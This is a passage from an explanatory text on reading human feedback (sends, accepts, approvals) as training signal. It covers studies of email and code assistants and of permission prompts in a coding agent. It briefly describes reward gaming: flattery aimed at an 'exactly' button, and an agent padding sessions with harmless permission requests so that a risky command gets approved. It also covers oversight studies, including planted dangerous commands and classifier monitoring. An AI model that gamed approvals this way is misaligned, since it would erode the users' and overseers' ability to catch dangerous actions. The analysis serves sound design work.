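| Stay silent | Only that no response came | Whether the user was content, bored or absent | Inference from the user's habits, if the system knows the user was watching |

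### A redesigned email assistant

Suppose the email assistant writes both short and full replies, and users send 80 of every 100 drafts of each kind. A reward learner assigns both kinds the same value, and filtered imitation copies them equally often.

The designer now replaces "send" with two buttons, "send: exactly what I wanted" and "send: good enough". "Delete" becomes "delete: wrong fact" and "delete: wrong tone". Each response still takes one click. The next 200 drafts might bring these results:

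| Response | Short replies | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what I wanted | 20 | 50 |
| Good enough | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong fact | 4 | 18 |
| Wrong tone | 16 | 2 |

Users still send 80 of each kind, but they clearly prefer the full replies. If the assistant imitates only the drafts that users marked as exactly right, 50 of its 70 examples (71%) are full replies. The designer can still use the "good enough" drafts to mark what is acceptable, without having the assistant imitate them. The intervention method EIL uses untouched actions in the same way.

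The reasons for deletion matter just as much. Most of the deleted full replies contained a factual error, perhaps because longer emails contain more facts. A learner that penalised those drafts as a whole would learn to write shorter replies. Among drafts without factual errors, users sent 98% of the full replies (80 of 82) and 83% of the short ones (80 of 96). The learner probably needs access to the user's calendar to get the facts right, and training on tone would not replace that.

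Each new button justifies a different interpretation of the user's response. If a user clicks "Exactly what I wanted", the system can treat the draft as a demonstration, which a plain "send" does not justify. If a user gives a reason for deleting a draft, that reason is a comment, and the system has less to infer about what the user intended.

With this design, busy users may press the same one of the two send buttons every time. The designer could show the extra buttons on a random one in twenty drafts and the plain ones on the rest. That collects less data, but users are more likely to choose deliberately. Rewarding the "exactly" button also gives the assistant a new target to exploit, so flattery remains a risk.

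### A separate channel for guidance

People will use a control for purposes the designer didn't intend if it is the only one they have. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people who taught a simulated robot by giving it rewards. The teachers used the reward signal both to comment on what the robot had just done and to guide what it did next.

A learner that treats every reward as feedback on past actions will learn the wrong thing from a reward meant to guide the next action. Suppose a robot turns away from a bowl, and the teacher gives it a reward meaning "now pick up the bowl". The algorithm attributes the reward to the turn, so the robot becomes more likely to turn away from bowls, which is nearly the opposite of what the teacher intended.

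Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could guide it separately from rewarding it. In the version that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe, the teacher points out an object on the screen and the robot chooses actions that lead to it. A second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. This result is useful to designers even though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cleaner rewards, since the guided robot also received information that the original robot never had.

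*Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of studies from the same research project, reports that people changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the robot better. It recommends that a learner make its state of mind visible, for example by looking at the object it intends to use next. A coding agent can do the equivalent by listing its next steps before it takes them, which gives the user a chance to object to any of them.

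### Advice compared with critique

If people want to say what should happen next, a designer could let them do so at any time. Researchers call this kind of input *advice*, as opposed to *critique*, which judges an action after the fact.

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked twenty people with no knowledge of machine learning to teach a simulated agent. Ten could only judge its last action as right or wrong, and the other ten could only recommend an action. Those who recommended actions were about twice as accurate and responded on more than twice as many steps. They also kept helping for longer and felt the agent followed their advice better. About two-thirds of the judgements were positive, which fits the bias towards praise described earlier.

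In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) had 24 participants each teach two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a video game. One agent learned from spoken critique such as "good job", using the policy-shaping method of Griffith and colleagues. The other learned from the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed each instruction immediately, kept going in that direction for a while, and did the same whenever it returned to the place where it had received the instruction.

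Participants rated the advice agent as less frustrating, clearer, quicker to respond, more intelligent and better at doing the task as they intended. It also needed less training time and earned a higher score, although people gave both agents about the same amount of input.

Part of this advantage comes from the algorithm rather than from advice itself. The advice agent followed each word of advice for several steps, and it always obeyed. Krening notes that agents that follow advice only some of the time frustrate people because they seem to ignore it. The critique agent also depended on software to sort free-form speech into praise and blame, whereas the advice agent only had to recognise four words. A fairer test would give both agents the same number of buttons and let critique carry over to later steps too. Still, in a master's thesis by Kircher that used different combinations of algorithms,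 advice worked better than feedback in most of the experiments with real people.

Advice can also preserve a preference that the reward leaves out. In Krening's simulations, two instructions took the agent along the shortest route, which ran beside the radiation and earned 102 points. Four instructions took it along a safer route that earned 100. The advice agent kept to the safer route, whereas an agent that maximised the score would eventually abandon it, whatever its teacher wanted.

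None of this helps users who don't know what the right action is, and the case for treating approval as reward began with those users. Wrong advice can also do lasting harm. Bignold and colleagues point out that an agent may never find the best policy if its adviser steers it away from actions it hasn't tried. A sensible interface would keep the accept and reject buttons and add a text box for users who know what they want instead.

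### Training people to fit the algorithm

A designer can also change how people use the buttons without changing the buttons themselves. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to give the feedback an algorithm assumes. Participants compared pairs of short clips from a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game.

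People can reasonably compare such clips in at least two ways. Suppose the goal is six moves away. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and picks up nothing.

- *Partial return* adds up the points within the clip. A earns −3 + 2 = −1 and B earns −3, so A is better by 2.
- *Regret* measures how much the moves cost compared with the best possible play. The best total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44, and B is still on course for it. After A, the goal is nine moves away, so the best possible total is −1 − 9 + 50 = 40. A has a regret of 4 and B of 0, so B is better.

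Regret resembles the advantage that COACH uses, except that it compares an action with the best policy instead of the current one. The two models turn the difference into a probability with the same S-shaped function. Someone who judges by partial return picks A 88% of the time, while someone who judges by regret picks B 98% of the time. An algorithm that assumes partial return would take a preference for B as evidence that coins are bad.

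The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards the partial return model or the regret model. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows where people's choices moved significantly towards the intended model.

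| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then asking about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Only the other changes are practical, because displaying the number requires knowing the true reward, which the algorithm is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game exhausted people. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already judged more by regret than by partial return.

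The evidence that this helps the learner is weaker. In most of the comparisons, algorithms learned better rewards from the influenced choices than from the control group's. The exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return, whose choices fitted the model much better but produced rewards that performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards from partial returns. Feedback that fits an algorithm's assumptions can therefore still lead to a poor result if those assumptions leave out something important.

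Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards a third model, based on expected outcomes, but it moved them significantly towards the regret model. The groups had only nine or ten people, so a designer shouldn't rely on any particular phrase from these experiments, but the results are a good reason to test the wording of a feedback button before collecting a lot of feedback with it.

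Just telling users that their clicks train the system may change what they click. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. A designer may want this from paid raters, but it is less welcome from someone choosing which email to send.

### What acceptance hides in code assistants

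Code assistants collect more accept and reject decisions than almost any other software, and researchers have examined what those decisions leave out. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied GitHub Copilot using records of about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft during two weeks of ordinary work.

They began by calculating when a suggestion saves time. Showing it costs the time to check it. If the programmer accepts, there is also the time to edit it, and if they reject it, they write the code themselves. If we ignore the delay while the model produces the suggestion, showing it saves time when the chance of acceptance is above

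checking time / (writing time − editing time).

Suppose checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds, editing it after accepting it takes 8, and writing the code by hand takes 20. The threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%, the same as in the simplified version of Cursor's reward. If editing takes 17 seconds instead, the threshold rises to 3/(20 − 17), or 100%, and the assistant should never show the suggestion. But accepting the suggestion produces the same record in both cases.

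The researchers couldn't apply the full formula because the records weren't detailed enough. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time. A log can show that ten seconds passed between a suggestion and a response, but not whether the programmer spent them reading the suggestion, thinking or looking something up.

This missing information affects the decision as well as the timing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. A model given only the code and the suggestion predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time, and adding the labels raised this to 84%. A rejection may thus mean only that the programmer was busy with something else when the suggestion arrived. In that case, a learner that treats the rejection as a judgment of the code will wrongly learn that the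 code was bad.

#### Filtering by predicted acceptance

Copilot already had a filter that hid suggestions with a low score. Jackson and colleagues report that the score depended on the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. They guess that it predicted the chance of acceptance, but nobody outside the company knew.

Mozannar and colleagues designed a two-stage filter for Copilot's suggestions. The first model uses only the code and the user's recent behaviour to predict whether a suggestion is worth generating. If the prediction is uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model determines whether to show it. In a test on past records, the filter could have hidden 25% of suggestions, and users had rejected 95% of those. A stricter setting would have hidden 53%, and users had rejected 91% of those.

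For the stricter setting, the paper estimates that acceptance would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warns that this is probably too high. A direct count gives 38%. The setting hides 52.9% of suggestions, and users had accepted 8.7% of those, which is 4.6% of all suggestions. That leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions out of every 47.1 shown. A company that judged its assistant by acceptance rate alone would count this as an improvement, even though no suggestion gets better and users lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

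When a filter wrongly hides a suggestion, the mistake also goes unrecorded, because users can't accept what they don't see. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden suggestions. Automatically showing a small random share of them would give a less biased check on the filter, but would interrupt users a little more often.

#### Why acceptance can favour short suggestions

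The problem gets worse if the system chooses which suggestion to show by how likely it is to be accepted. Suppose each line of a seven-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, and the programmer accepts only flawless code. The first line alone has a 90% chance of being accepted, while the whole suggestion has a 48% chance (0.9⁷). A system that maximises the chance of acceptance will therefore offer one line at a time.

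Mozannar and colleagues looked for this bias in a model that predicts acceptance from the code and the suggestion. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model score the fragments. Since every fragment came from a correct solution, the complete solution should have scored highest. When the programmer had already written the first few lines, the highest-scoring fragment was among the shortest fifth for more than 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. When the model was given only the problem description, it showed no bias toward short fragments. Some of the bias may come from the training data rather than from using acceptance as the goal, because Copilot may have shown programmers mostly short suggestions.

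A reward that accounts for length can offset this. The formula from Chitnis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, adds value for the characters an accepted suggestion saves and subtracts value for the time it takes to read each suggestion, accepted or not. If each line has ten characters, the single-line suggestion scores about 8 and the seven-line suggestion about 28, even though users reject the longer one more than half the time.

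#### Measuring what survives

Another remedy is to check later what happened to the accepted text. Cursor's tests of its coding agent counted how often the agent's edits stayed in users' code. This measure separates suggestions that programmers kept from those they accepted and then rewrote. Copilot's records omit the time spent on such rewriting. An email assistant could look for follow-up corrections such as "Sorry, I meant Friday."

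Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Code can survive because nobody reads it, and good code can disappear when a project changes direction. Rewarding the share of text that survives favours short, safe suggestions, while rewarding the total amount favours long ones. Waiting a day to see what survives also makes the data too old for the model to learn from it on Cursor's two-hour schedule. And because survival is an outcome, rewarding it gives up part of the protection that MONA gets from judging actions before their results are known.

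### Approval by habit

All these measures depend on somebody having looked at the proposal, which is doubtful when an agent asks permission many times an hour. Bignold and colleagues describe an older study in which people who had to answer a learner's constant questions said they would "turn their brain off".

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude Code would stop asking for permission by default, it reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, as mentioned earlier, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. So the same people do reject proposals when the interface gives them something worth reading.

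Anthropic tested whether people were reading permission requests by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

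The company was justifying a change to its own product. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline within a session is stronger evidence because it compares people under the same conditions, though it may not extend to milder kinds of suggestion. Chitnis and colleagues studied nine people typing and found no sign that the number of earlier suggestions affected acceptance.

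These figures give a rough estimate of how informative an approval is as training data. Assume that users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.864, or 1.12. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, approval lowers that risk from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal is more informative and raises the risk to 4.4%, but most refused commands are still harmless, and the user refused them because they wanted something else. After 50 requests, the multiplier for an approval is 1.02.

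A designer who gave the agent +1 for every approval would mostly be rewarding it for asking. Even with −1 for every rejection, the average reward for a dangerous command would be 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 early in a session and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 late in it. An agent that counts future rewards could therefore gain by sending dozens of harmless requests before a risky one. Filtered imitation would also be unsafe, because it would copy most of the dangerous commands.

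Some approvals aren't separate decisions. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If the log marks every command run under such a rule as approved, one decision can become thousands of training examples.

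A designer could adapt the planted command to measure how carefully people read. The interface would occasionally show a request whose right answer is known, without running anything, and the designer would use the results to set the reliability C in the Advise formula, with separate values for approvals and refusals. Frequent tests would be unwise, because each one interrupts users, who may resent being tested.

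Asking less often is probably the better solution. In Claude Code's new default mode, an automatic classifier checks each action, blocks the risky ones and lets the others through. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The user still gets a question when the agent can't find a safer way to proceed. Answers to these rarer questions should be more informative, because there is usually something to decide, but they come from unusual cases, so we can learn little from them about ordinary work. For commands that ran without a question, the log should record that the classifier allowed them, not that a person approved them.
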